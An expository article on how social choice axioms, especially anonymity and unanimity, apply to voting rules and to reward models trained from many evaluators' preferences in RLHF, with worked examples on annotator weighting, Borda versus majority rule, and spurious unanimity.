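# Combining evaluators' preferences: what anonymity and unanimity require of voting rules and learned reward models

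## What is combined when a system learns from many evaluators?

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to combine several people's preferences or judgments into one collective result. It began in eighteenth-century France, where Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet defended rival ways of counting votes. It took its modern form in the 1950s, when the economist Kenneth Arrow moved from studying particular voting methods to asking which conditions any method can meet. Theorists call these conditions axioms. Anonymity, one of the most basic, requires that the result not depend on who gave which judgments. Unanimity requires that if everyone prefers one option to another, the preferred option ranks higher in the collective result.

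Researchers now apply the theory to machine learning because many systems learn how to behave from the judgments of people who disagree. Depending on the setting, researchers call these people voters, annotators or reviewers. Here, *evaluator* means any of them, and *option* means whatever they compare.

### Three settings

The developer of a language model cannot write down everything that makes an answer good. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that people recognize a good answer more easily than they can define one. Developers therefore ask people to compare answers. An evaluator reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. The developer then fits a *reward model* to many of these choices. This is a learned function that gives each response a number, with higher numbers for the kinds of response that evaluators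 tend to pick. Further training makes high-reward responses more probable. The procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Peer review combines scores. At ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, each reviewer rates a paper's soundness, presentation and contribution and also gives an overall score. The conference then turns several reviewers' scores into one decision. Two reviewers can agree on every criterion and still give different overall scores because one puts more weight on contribution. In *Learning What Evaluators Value*, Kitch and Shah (2026) estimated how the reviewing community as a whole maps criteria to overall scores. They estimated that nearly 16% of the 2026 decisions would change if every reviewer used that mapping, based on a simplified model of how the conference decides.

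In the third setting, which the classical theory describes, people rank options, as when a committee ranks job candidates. The options are fixed before anyone votes, and every voter can rank them all. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) lists the ways reward modeling differs. The possible responses are unlimited, each evaluator judges only a few of them, and only a few evaluators judge any given response. An election has to produce a winner from a known list, but a reward model must also score responses that nobody has judged.

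### Noisy observers or different values

*Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2012) contrasts two explanations for why judgments conflict. Voters may want different things, in which case the purpose of voting is to find a good compromise. Or some options may be better than others regardless of what anyone thinks, and each vote is a noisy estimate of that quality. *Estimation* means inferring the true quality from noisy votes, while *aggregation* in the strict sense means settling on one output for people whose values differ.

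Estimation has an outside test, which is accuracy. Its founding result is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. Suppose a yes-or-no question has a correct answer, each evaluator finds it with the same probability $p$ greater than one half (but short of certainty), and their errors are independent. Then, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains, the majority is more likely to be right than any single evaluator, and its chance of being right approaches 1 as the group grows. With $p = 0.6$, a majority of five is right about 68% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. The result depends heavily on the assumptions. With $p = 0.4$, a large group is almost certain to be wrong, and if everyone copies a few opinion leaders, the extra votes add almost no information.

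None of this gives an evaluator a claim to equal treatment. Suppose five evaluators judge independently, and one is right 90% of the time while the other four are each right 55% of the time. Their majority is right only about 72% of the time, so a designer who wants the truth should follow the expert and ignore the other four. The four have no grounds to object if they also want the right answer.

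When values diverge, as when three people want blunt answers and two want gentle ones, no later discovery will show that the two were mistaken. A designer therefore can't test the output for accuracy and can defend it only by how the rule treats the evaluators. Fairness axioms specify that treatment. Dai and Fleisig similarly observe that axioms are meant for cases without an obvious "ground truth".

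A dataset's labels alone seldom show which of the two tasks it poses. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines a hate-speech dataset with three annotators per post, where a 2–1 split might mean that one annotator has a different standard for hate speech or misread the post. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) identifies an assumption in the standard pipeline that when annotators disagree, aggregation recovers "the true signal". Work on pluralistic alignment, which tries to make systems reflect more than one set of values, disputes this. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) likewise attributes part of the disagreement among annotators to ambiguous language and differences in values.

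Larger datasets help with this question but don't settle it. *Whose Gold?* (2026) uses MultiPref, which contains 10,461 comparisons between the outputs of six models, each labeled by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. The two groups disagreed substantially on individual items but ranked the six models identically. The rankings matched largely because there were so few models. With ten models, the same perturbation changed the ranking with probability 0.86. The disagreement on individual items is also consistent with both explanations, since experts may notice errors that crowdworkers miss or may want something different from an answer. Few public datasets allow even this much checking, because few keep each annotator's labels. HelpSteer2, for example, contains only combined scores.

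### The Bradley–Terry model

Reward-model training formally takes the side of estimation. Its usual basis is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a reward $r(x,y)$, and that an evaluator prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability

$$P_x(y \succ y') = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{e^{r(x,y)} + e^{r(x,y')}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

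The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. It is 50% when the rewards are equal, about 73% for a lead of 1, and about 88% for a lead of 2.

Training looks for the parameters $\theta$ of the reward model that make the observed labels most probable. Write $\mathcal{D}$ for the dataset, and $y^+$ and $y^-$ for the preferred and the rejected response in each comparison. Maximizing the probability of the labels is the same as minimizing the loss

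$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-) \in \mathcal{D}} \log\Big(1 + e^{-\left(r_\theta(x,y^+) - r_\theta(x,y^-)\right)}\Big).$$

A label adds about 0.13 to the loss if the model scores the preferred response 2 points higher than the other, about 0.69 if it scores them equally, and about 2.13 if it scores the preferred response 2 points lower. Comparisons that the model gets badly wrong therefore have the largest effect on the parameters.

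Suppose five evaluators compare the same two responses, and three pick the first. If the model can set the two rewards freely, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability of picking the first response equals the observed share, 3/5, which puts the rewards $\ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$ apart. This is the right fit for a population in which each evaluator would pick the first response 60% of the time. A population in which 60% always want the first response and 40% always want the second produces the same reward model, because only the counts enter the loss.

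For this reason, Halpern and colleagues treat fitting a reward model to the preferences of people who inherently disagree as a form of preference aggregation, whatever statistical justification is given for it. Under idealized conditions, it amounts to a version of Borda's voting rule. It can then be judged by the same criteria as any voting rule, which first need to be defined.

### Profiles, rules and the two axioms

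Let $N = \{1, \dots, n\}$ be the evaluators and $X$ the set of options, and write $a \succ_i b$ when evaluator $i$ prefers $a$ to $b$.

- A *profile* is the list of all evaluators' rankings, $P = (\succ_1, \dots, \succ_n)$.
- An *aggregation rule* is a function $f$ that assigns an output $f(P)$ to every profile $P$.
- A *winner* is a single option, $f(P) \in X$.
- A *collective ranking* is an ordering of all the options, $f(P) = {\succ}$.
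- A *scoring function* gives every option a number, $f(P) = r$ with $r: X \to \mathbb{R}$.
- A *lottery* gives every option a probability, $f(P) = p$ with $p(a) \ge 0$ and $\sum_{a \in X} p(a) = 1$.
- *Anonymity* holds if $f(\succ_1, \dots, \succ_n) = f(\succ_{\pi(1)}, \dots, \succ_{\pi(n)})$ for every profile and every reordering $\pi$ of the evaluators.
- *Unanimity* holds if, whenever $a \succ_i b$ for every $i \in N$, the collective ranking has $a \succ b$.

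When evaluators give scores, the profile lists their scores instead of their rankings. Scoring functions carry the most detail about the options. Sorting the scores gives a ranking, and the top of the ranking is a winner, but the ranking does not determine the scores. A reward model is a scoring function. A trained language model is closer to a lottery, since it assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt.

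Unanimity takes a different form for each kind of output. If every evaluator prefers $a$ to $b$, a scoring function must have $r(a) > r(b)$, a rule that names a single winner must not name $b$, and a lottery, on the usual strict reading, must give $b$ probability zero.

The result of an anonymous rule depends only on how many voters submitted each ballot, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* builds into its notation. Neither anonymity nor unanimity implies the other. A rule that always copies evaluator 1's ranking satisfies unanimity but violates anonymity. A rule that always returns the same fixed ranking is anonymous, but it violates unanimity whenever all the evaluators disagree with that ranking about the same pair.

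### Five evaluators, two winners

Three evaluators rank A first, B second and C third. Two evaluators rank B first, C second and A third. Three of the five therefore prefer A to B, the same three prefer A to C, and all five prefer B to C.

| Pair | Prefer the first option | Prefer the second option |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 3 | 2 |
| A against C | 3 | 2 |
| B against C | 5 | 0 |

*Pairwise majority* takes each pair separately and puts $a$ above $b$ if more evaluators prefer $a$ to $b$ than the reverse. Here A beats B, A beats C, and B beats C, so the majority ranking is A, B, C. (The procedure does not always yield a ranking, since majorities can run in a circle.)

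The *Borda score* of an option adds up the votes it receives across all its pairings:

$$\text{Borda}(a) = \sum_{b \neq a} \big|\{i \in N : a \succ_i b\}\big|.$$

A receives 3 + 3 = 6, B receives 2 + 5 = 7, and C receives 0 + 2 = 2, so the Borda ranking is B, A, C. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, gives both this pairwise count and an equivalent count by rank. With $m$ options, each evaluator gives $m-1$ points to the top option, $m-2$ to the next, and so on down to 0. B gets one point from each of the three evaluators who rank it second and two points from each of the two who rank it first, for a total of 7 again.

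Both procedures use only the counts in the table, so both are anonymous. All five evaluators put B above C, and so do both outputs. But A wins under pairwise majority and B wins under Borda, because only Borda takes the size of each victory into account. A has two pairwise wins, and pairwise majority counts a 3–2 win the same as a 5–0 win. Every vote adds to a Borda score, so B's 5–0 win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A.

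This is a small example of the old dispute between Condorcet and Borda, which also arises in larger groups. The encyclopedia's entry on voting methods gives a case with 21 voters and four candidates in which C beats every rival head to head, including B by 11 votes to 10, but B has a higher Borda score than C, 44 to 38. All 21 voters rank B above D, which helps give B the higher score. According to the entry, scholars still disagree about whether B or C should win.

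If the task were estimation, the choice between the rules would depend on how evaluators err, which someone could in principle measure. Condorcet assumed that an evaluator gets each pair of options right with the same probability, above one half. Under that assumption, the most likely true ranking is the one that contradicts the fewest pairwise judgments, a result that *Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics* (2021) credits to the mathematician Peyton Young. For the five evaluators, that ranking is A, B, C, which contradicts four of their fifteen judgments, while B, A, C contradicts five. Conitzer and Sandholm constructed a different model of error, in which a vote's probability doubles with each place higher that it ranks the truly best option. Under their model, the Borda winner is the best estimate, and these five votes are twice as probable if B is the best option as they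 are if A is. If the three evaluators and the other two differ in their values, there are no errors to measure, and anonymity and unanimity leave the choice between A and B open.

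## What does anonymity require, and whom does it count equally?

Let $J_i$ be evaluator $i$'s complete set of judgments, whether that is a ranking of every option or labels on only a handful of pairs. A rule is anonymous if its output stays the same under every reordering $\pi$ of the evaluators, where each set $J_i$ is moved as a whole. A voting rule that lets a committee's chair break ties is not anonymous, because the result flips if the chair exchanges ballots with a member on the other side of a tied vote.

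Anonymity is a weak requirement. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, point out that an AI system that ignores everybody satisfies it, because it treats everyone equally. They want an axiom that guarantees each person some effect on the output, and as a first step they propose *participation*, which requires that stating a preference never gets you a worse outcome than staying silent. But a system that ignores everybody satisfies that too, because its output is the same either way. Unanimity excludes such a system, just as it excludes a fixed ranking. With only two options, a few more conditions leave only majority rule (May's theorem). Even a rule that satisfies both anonymity and unanimity can give evaluators very unequal influence.

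### Eight labels against six

Suppose a reward model assigns one score to each of two answer styles, A and B. Each comparison shows one answer in each style. One evaluator labels 8 comparisons and picks A every time. Two others label 3 comparisons each and pick B every time.

| Method | Total for A | Total for B | Fitted $r_A - r_B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool all labels | 8 | 6 | +0.29 |
| One vote per person | 1 | 2 | −0.69 |

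The standard loss pools the labels. It is lowest when the predicted probability of choosing A is 8/14, which puts A ahead by $\ln(8/6) \approx 0.29$. To give each person one vote, divide each label's contribution by the number $m_i$ of labels that its evaluator gave:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{person}}(\theta) = \sum_{i \in N} \frac{1}{m_i} \sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-) \in J_i} \log\Big(1 + e^{-\left(r_\theta(x,y^+) - r_\theta(x,y^-)\right)}\Big).$$

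The eight labels for A now count 1/8 each and the six for B count 1/3 each, so B leads by $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

Both methods are anonymous. If the first evaluator had submitted the three labels for B and the second the eight for A, neither result would change. Under pooling, whoever submits more labels has more influence, and anonymity allows this as long as it would be true of any evaluator.

The definition swaps *complete* sets of labels, which matters because moving individual labels between evaluators can change the vote by person. Suppose the same fourteen labels are redistributed, with the same number per person, so that the first evaluator has two for A and six for B while the other two have three for A each. The pooled count is still 8 to 6 for A, but the vote by person moves from 2 to 1 for B to 2.25 to 0.75 for A, because the first evaluator's single vote is now split. A developer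 can therefore count people equally only by knowing which labels came from the same person. Pseudonyms are enough for this, but a dataset stripped of annotator identifiers, which is "anonymous" in the everyday sense, makes equal votes impossible.

Whether each person should get one vote depends on what the labels measure. If they are noisy readings of one shared quality, each label is evidence about that quality and there is a good case for pooling them, although labels from one person may share that person's mistakes. If the evaluators want different things, eight labels from one person make the developer more certain about what that person wants, but they are not evidence that anyone else wants it.

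Taking a majority vote on each comparison doesn't guarantee annotators equal influence either. It stops one person from dominating a single comparison, but someone who labels a thousand comparisons still takes part in a thousand votes. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) describes the majority label as standard practice and compares it with using every annotator's label as a separate training example. Reward models trained on every label still didn't reflect disagreement well, predicting similar reward gaps for comparisons that divided the annotators and comparisons with high agreement.

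### How many labels each evaluator gives

Real datasets are at least as lopsided as the example. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024) gives counts for the public Reddit TL;DR data, in which workers chose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post.

| | Top 10 workers | Top 40 workers |
|---|---|---|
| Training comparisons | 23,299 | 38,065 |
| Share of the 16,294 evaluation comparisons | 30% | 80% |

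For training, the top ten evaluators averaged about 2,330 comparisons each, and the next thirty averaged about 490. In a pooled loss, a typical evaluator in the first group therefore had nearly five times the influence of one in the second.

Anthropic's early data looks similar. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) report that when they reviewed their crowdworkers, roughly 20 people accounted for about 80% of the data. The researchers gave every comparison equal weight. The same pattern appears in three older crowdsourced datasets of image descriptions, questions and verification votes, where *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) found that the busiest 20% of workers did about 90% of the work.

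One remedy is to discard labels. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) kept the five most prolific TL;DR workers and sampled the same number of comparisons from each. This gives those five workers equal influence and everyone else none. Dividing by $m_i$ keeps all the labels, but a careless click from someone who labeled three comparisons counts for a third of a vote.

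### Who is on the list

The reordering $\pi$ only applies to evaluators in $N$, so no test of anonymity will detect that someone has been left out of $N$. Leaving them out has the same effect on the output as giving them a weight of zero.

Developers exercise a good deal of control over who the evaluators are. Bai and colleagues invited US-based workers with a "master" qualification on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and chose whom to keep mainly by how sophisticated and varied their dialogues were. They had tried a general and international pool and judged its work to be worse, based on spot checks rather than a systematic study. OpenAI's researchers went further for InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback. Coyne (2026) recounts in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that they screened applicants partly by agreement with their own judgments, with a soft cutoff at 75%, and said that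 they were aligning the model to their own preferences.

Even when a majority vote is anonymous, its result can depend on which evaluators are recruited. *Hidden Consensus* cites a 2024 survey of young Malaysians on whether to keep privileges for Bumiputera (Malays and other indigenous groups) or treat all races and religions equally. Respondents split 49% to 48% nationally, but 73% of Malay respondents favored the privileges, while 65% of East Malaysian respondents favored equal treatment.

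Coyne proposes asking what role the annotators play. They may *extend* the designers' judgment to cases that the designers have no time for, in which case the designers can overrule them at will. They may provide *evidence* about a fact or about what a community believes. Or they may have *authority*, as a representative sample of the public, to settle how the system should behave. The case for equal votes is strongest when annotators have authority, and most arguments for unequal weights assume that they have one of the other two roles.

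### Weights for accuracy

The best-known argument for unequal weights is that some people are right more often. Suppose either A or B is correct, each equally likely beforehand, and evaluators err independently, with evaluator $i$ right with probability $p_i$. A vote for A multiplies the odds that A is correct by $p_i/(1-p_i)$, and a vote for B divides the odds by the same factor. In logarithms,

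$$\log \frac{\Pr(\text{A correct})}{\Pr(\text{B correct})} = \sum_{i \text{ votes A}} w_i - \sum_{i \text{ votes B}} w_i, \qquad w_i = \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

So the most accurate rule is a weighted majority with these weights, as the economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush showed. Accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 give weights of about 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41. If the first evaluator says A and the other two say B, the odds are 4 to 1 for A. Outvoting the first evaluator would take six people with an accuracy of 0.6. The weight is zero for someone who guesses at random and negative for someone who is usually wrong.

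The mathematics is sound, but a developer has to estimate $p_i$ to use it. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) measured how often labelers agreed with the researchers' own preferences. Agreement ranged from about 65% to about 85%, which would translate into weights of 0.62 and 1.73. The low figure combines the least proficient labelers with the hardest comparisons, so it does not measure skill alone. More importantly, the weights would give more influence to labelers who agree with the researchers. That is what a developer wants if annotators are meant to extend the researchers' judgment, but it is hard to defend if they are meant to represent the public.

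Independence also looks doubtful. Taking the most common label from three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If three independent labelers each had a 72% chance of being right on each comparison, their majority label would have been right about 81% of the time. Either labelers tend to disagree with the researchers in the same way, or some comparisons are so hard that everyone, including the researchers, is close to guessing. The researchers also found that filtering the data generally made the reward model less accurate.

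When designers have no outside standard, they often estimate annotators' reliability from the labels themselves. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) describes a system in which all annotators start with the same weight. An annotator's weight rises when they agree with the weighted consensus and falls when they don't, so anyone who agrees more often than not tends to reach the maximum. This makes sense for sorting products into categories, where there usually is a right answer. But if three of five people always want blunt answers and the other two always want gentle ones, the same rule raises the three to the maximum weight and lowers the weight of the two, although nobody has made a mistake.

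NVIDIA's preference data has a cruder version of the same problem. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), the researchers averaged only the three most similar annotations on each task, to exclude outliers. If five annotators score their preference for the first response as 2, 2, 1, −2 and −2, the mean of all five rounds to 0, a tie. The mean of the closest three rounds to 2, and the two dissenters' scores are not counted. The researchers report that this step, together with removing tasks on which the annotations were too far apart, raised a standard agreement statistic (Cohen's κ) to 0.843. But removing dissenting scores raises agreement whether the dissenters were careless or simply had different preferences.

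*Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a way to filter labels from ordinary users, who see answers from a stronger and a weaker model. Attentive users should prefer the stronger model more often, so the method estimates each user's attentiveness from their choices and keeps only the attentive users' labels. It may therefore misclassify an attentive user who prefers the weaker model's style.

None of these three methods breaks anonymity. Each computes its weights from the judgments, so if two people swap all their judgments, they swap weights too. Giving extra votes to people with graduate degrees would break anonymity, because a degree stays with the person when the judgments are swapped. Yet the degree is arguably the more neutral criterion, since it doesn't depend on agreeing with the majority. The MultiPref dataset has two experts and two crowdworkers per comparison. According to *ResponseRank*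 (2025), its official labels come from a simple majority of the four, so the experts get no extra weight.

### Weights for stakes

A bad AI system can harm some people more than others. If a company uses one to filter job applications, it may waste some of a recruiter's time, but it may also keep an applicant from getting a job. If three recruiters and two applicants vote, an anonymous majority rule lets the recruiters outvote the applicants. For this reason, Bachmann and colleagues doubt that anonymity is always appropriate for AI systems.

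Deciding who sets the weights is difficult. Bachmann and colleagues suggest doing this democratically too, for instance through a deliberative council with expert advisers. The council also needs a voting rule, and if its members have unequal weights, somebody must justify those, so equal votes at some level seem hard to avoid.

Designers can also respond to stakes without giving people different weights. They can restrict a vote to the people the decision affects, track whose preferences keep losing over many decisions, or ask how strongly people feel. Anonymity allows the content of a ballot to matter, so a rule that adds up scores with equal weights can let two strong preferences beat three weak ones if the scores are comparable and honest.

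### Inconsistent annotators

Some labels may not express a preference at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, compared the scores that the same annotator gave to pairs of nearly identical items, and counted a gap of at least 15 points on a 100-point scale as inconsistent. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations with language models, 19.9% of 683 pairs were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, 35.7% of 673 pairs were. One PRISM annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

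The gap between pooled labels and people also appears here. The median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of their own pairs, compared with 19.9% across all pairs pooled together. If everyone had contributed the same number of pairs, the pooled rate would have to exceed 28% with a median that high. Taken at face value, the figures imply that the people who contributed many pairs were much more consistent than the rest.

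Dropping unreliable annotators changes the result. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators rated harm about 13 points higher than the others, and removing the inconsistent ones flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. A developer who filters for consistency therefore also chooses a stricter standard of harm. Part of the link between consistency and higher ratings may be an artifact, since an annotator who gives every prompt 100 will look perfectly consistent. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so the filter does not obviously remove one kind of person. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether filtering produces a better reward model.

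When an annotator rates an item inconsistently, it is often better to drop the item than the annotator. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases where PRISM annotators gave clearly different scores to exactly the same exchange. They classified 25 as having no underlying preference, including every case that involved generic content such as greetings. The lack of a stable opinion about a greeting is little reason to discard someone's views on politics.

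### Weights to match a population

Suppose eight of ten evaluators belong to group X and two to group Y, while the public is half X and half Y. Six X members choose A, and the other two X members and both Y members choose B, so A wins 6 to 4. Pollsters would correct the imbalance by weighting each person by their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample, which gives 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for X and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for Y. A's support falls to $6 \times 0.625 = 3.75$ out of 10, and B wins.

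The weighting violates anonymity. If one X member who chose A swaps ballots with one Y member who chose B, A's support rises to 5.625 and A wins again. Anonymity holds only within each group. But the people in the sample may be the wrong ones to treat equally. If they stand in for a public of millions, the weights restore equality among the people represented but give up equality among the representatives, which seems a fair trade-off.

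With these weights, two people represent half the public, and by the usual approximation the ten weighted judgments carry about as much information as 6.4 equally weighted ones. The correction also assumes that the Y members who signed up resemble those who did not. Someone also has to choose which groups to balance, since weights that balance age can leave region or religion as skewed as before. In *jury learning*, a method that Coyne discusses, the developer makes this choice explicitly by modeling each annotator separately and then specifying which groups determine the output, and in what proportions. This is more transparent than leaving the mix to chance, but it leaves the decision to the developer. Coyne adds that proportional weights may not be enough, because a small minority may need some influence even where its size would give it almost none.

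### When the evaluators are principles

In *Constitutional AI*, developers write a list of principles and a language model judges which of two responses follows them better. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) treats each principle as a voter, so one votes for the more helpful response and another for the less toxic one. Anonymity then means that swapping all the judgments made under helpfulness with all those made under harmlessness would leave the output unchanged, so neither principle has priority.

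It's not clear why anyone would want to count principles equally. Principles, unlike people, can't be wronged by unequal treatment, and a developer may have good reasons to put avoiding serious harm above being concise. The requirement is also easy to get around. Hollender and Kraiczy note that a principle with two-thirds of the weight is equivalent to two identical principles among three equal ones. Whoever drafts the list can therefore double the influence of "avoid harm" by splitting it into two rules that nearly always agree.

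Unequal numbers of comparisons matter here too. In Hollender and Kraiczy's setup, the loss sums over each principle's own set of comparisons, so a principle that applies to more comparisons adds more terms. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers judge either helpfulness or harmfulness, and collected about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmfulness comparisons. If these are pooled with equal weight, helpfulness has about 2.7 times as many terms in the loss. The ratio may matter less in practice, since Bai and colleagues found that larger preference models were much less sensitive to the mix of the two kinds of data.

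Anonymity matters morally again one step earlier, when people choose the principles. The developer usually chooses them, which Coyne classes as extending the designers' own judgment. In a variant called Collective Constitutional AI, members of the public supply the principles. Bachmann and colleagues see this as an election with several winners, in which people vote on candidate values and the winning set is the constitution. They also note that the existing procedure offers no formal guarantees about how it treats those voters.

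## What does unanimity require, and when is agreement a poor guide?

Writers use the word *unanimity* for several conditions of different strength, and a rule can meet one of them and fail another.

- *Identical rankings*: if all evaluators submit the same ranking, the rule returns it unchanged.
- *Shared first choice*: if all evaluators rank $a$ first, the rule puts $a$ first.
- *Pairwise unanimity*: the axiom as defined earlier, under which the rule ranks $a$ above $b$ if all evaluators do. Economists also call it weak Pareto, after Vilfredo Pareto.
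- *Strong Pareto*: if at least one evaluator prefers $a$ to $b$ and nobody prefers $b$ to $a$, the rule ranks $a$ above $b$. If everyone is indifferent, it ranks them equal.

### Telling the versions apart

Suppose one evaluator ranks A, B, C and another ranks A, C, B. The rankings differ, so a rule could put A last and still satisfy the identical-rankings condition. The shared-first-choice condition requires A on top. (It is strictly stronger only for rules that name a winner. A rule that returns a whole ranking could put the shared favorite first and still scramble the places below it.)

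A common committee procedure separates a shared first choice from pairwise unanimity. Three evaluators rank four options:

| Evaluator | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | B, D, C, A |
| 2 | A, B, D, C |
| 3 | C, A, B, D |

The committee votes on A against B, then on the winner against C, then on that winner against D. A beats B, C beats A, and D beats C, each by 2 to 1. So D wins, although all three evaluators prefer B to D. The procedure would still choose an option that everyone ranked first, because that option would win every vote it was in.

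Strong Pareto differs from pairwise unanimity when some evaluators are indifferent. If one evaluator prefers A to B and four are indifferent, pairwise unanimity does not apply, but strong Pareto requires A to rank above B. Bachmann and colleagues use strong Pareto without the clause about universal indifference and call it *Pareto efficiency*. They stress that it is not a fairness condition, since an outcome that is ideal for one person and terrible for everyone else can satisfy it.

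In reward modeling, a missing label doesn't mean the annotator is indifferent. If a developer treated it as indifference, unanimity would require the model to follow a single annotator's label on any pair that nobody else had seen. Hollender and Kraiczy avoid this by applying unanimity only to pairs that every voter has compared. When only a handful of annotators out of hundreds label each comparison, there may be no such pair.

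### How often large groups agree

If each of $n$ evaluators independently prefers A to B with probability 0.95, they all do with probability $0.95^n$.

| Evaluators | 3 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that all agree | 86% | 77% | 60% | 8% | 0.0035% |

Fifty evaluators judging independently would all agree half the time only if each had a probability of about 0.986 of preferring the same option. Partly for this reason, Hollender and Kraiczy consider the unanimity axiom more relevant to a constitution with a few principles than to a large pool of raters.

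The table assumes that every comparison is equally divisive, which makes unanimity look rarer than it probably is. Suppose that everyone agrees on half the comparisons, because one answer is gibberish, and that each evaluator agrees with probability 0.9 on the other half. The average agreement rate is still 0.95, but 50 evaluators are now unanimous on just over half the comparisons. Even if only 8% of comparisons were unanimous, a hundred responses would give about 380 unanimous pairs out of 4,950.

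Unanimity can be a good test of a rule even if it seldom applies. If a rule overrides a preference that every evaluator shares, its designer can't point to anyone who wanted the result, as they could if it had overridden a 3–2 majority. A reward model that clearly gets a 50–0 pair wrong will probably get a 49–1 pair wrong too, because flipping one label in fifty usually changes the result only slightly when the loss adds up labels. Hollender and Kraiczy call the axiom a "minimal requirement", yet trained reward models can violate it.

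Bachmann and colleagues suggest counting violations of unanimity rather than requiring that there be none. A tester can sample alternative outputs and check whether everyone prefers one of them to the system's output, but this requires knowing a lot about what else the system could have produced. A more practical check is to run the system twice, with and without the stakeholders' stated preferences. If everyone prefers the output produced without those preferences, consulting the stakeholders made the output worse.

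### When everyone makes the same mistake

Fifty evaluators may all prefer a fluent medical answer because none of them can spot the error in it. When errors have a common cause, complete agreement can be a warning sign. Suppose each evaluator independently judges ordinary comparisons correctly 95% of the time, but one comparison in a hundred contains a flaw that fools everybody. All fifty then agree on the right answer in only 7.7% of ordinary comparisons, but they agree on the wrong answer in every flawed one, so about 12% of unanimous verdicts are wrong. If one comparison in ten has such a flaw, the figure is 59%. A 45–5 verdict is much more likely to be right in this model, because evaluators never split on a flawed comparison.

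*(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) argues that a decision maker who doubts a panel's overall expertise may reject a valuation that all the experts share and take a safe option instead.

One reply is that the problem lies with the evaluators. An aggregation rule uses only their judgments, so it cannot detect when all of them are wrong. On this view, the developer should recruit specialists or show evaluators the sources rather than change the axiom.

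That reply is mostly right, but it doesn't cover an example in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015). In it, an urn holds many balls, say 10% of them white and the rest black. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. An observer who saw neither ball asks each of them whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be even or odd. A person who drew black expects no white balls and answers "even". A person who drew white expects to be the only one and answers "odd", with 90% confidence. If both answer "odd", both must have drawn white, so the total is two, which is even.

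The observer, knowing only the set-up and the two people's answers, should therefore conclude the opposite of what both say. The case depends on the two not hearing each other, since Mongin notes that both switch to "even" once they exchange answers. Annotators who label alone also lack each other's information. But a developer could rarely reverse their verdict with this much confidence, because doing so requires a precise model of how each annotator's private information led to their label.

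None of this applies to pure matters of taste. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) argue that tastes cannot be wrong but beliefs can. Mongin is skeptical even of shared tastes, because what people prefer is not always good for them. His example is someone who prefers to keep smoking although stopping would be better on the whole.

### Agreement for incompatible reasons

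Mongin's main objection concerns people who agree on an option for different reasons. He imagines a poor country whose inhabitants all want a bridge to a fast-growing neighboring country. One group expects the bridge to bring in so many goods and people that the old way of life will end, and welcomes that change. The other group expects so little traffic that the old way of life will survive and become slightly more convenient. If the second group believed the first group's forecast, it would oppose the bridge. Mongin calls this *spurious unanimity* and argues that it is not a reason to build the bridge.

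We can reproduce the problem with numbers. An *act* is an option whose result depends on which of two states of the world, $s$ or $t$, holds. Doing nothing is worth 0 to both evaluators.

| | Probability of $s$ | Value in $s$ | Value in $t$ | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1 | 0.9 | +1 | −2 | 0.9 − 0.2 = +0.7 |
| Evaluator 2 | 0.1 | −2 | +1 | −0.2 + 0.9 = +0.7 |
| Sum of values | | −1 | −1 | |

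Both evaluators prefer the act to doing nothing, so unanimity requires the group to choose it. But whichever state holds, one of them gains 1 and the other loses 2, for a total of −1.

Adding the values assumes that one evaluator's points are worth as much as the other's, but the diagnosis doesn't need that assumption. If both evaluators gave $s$ the same probability $p$, the first would want the act only if $p > 2/3$ and the second only if $p < 1/3$, so no single belief supports both preferences. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler count unanimity only if some shared belief would lead everyone to the same preference.

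*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives another example, in which two gentlemen agree to a duel. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing (fatally) at −5, and each is at least 85% sure that he will win. Both therefore prefer to fight, although at least one of them is badly wrong about his chances.

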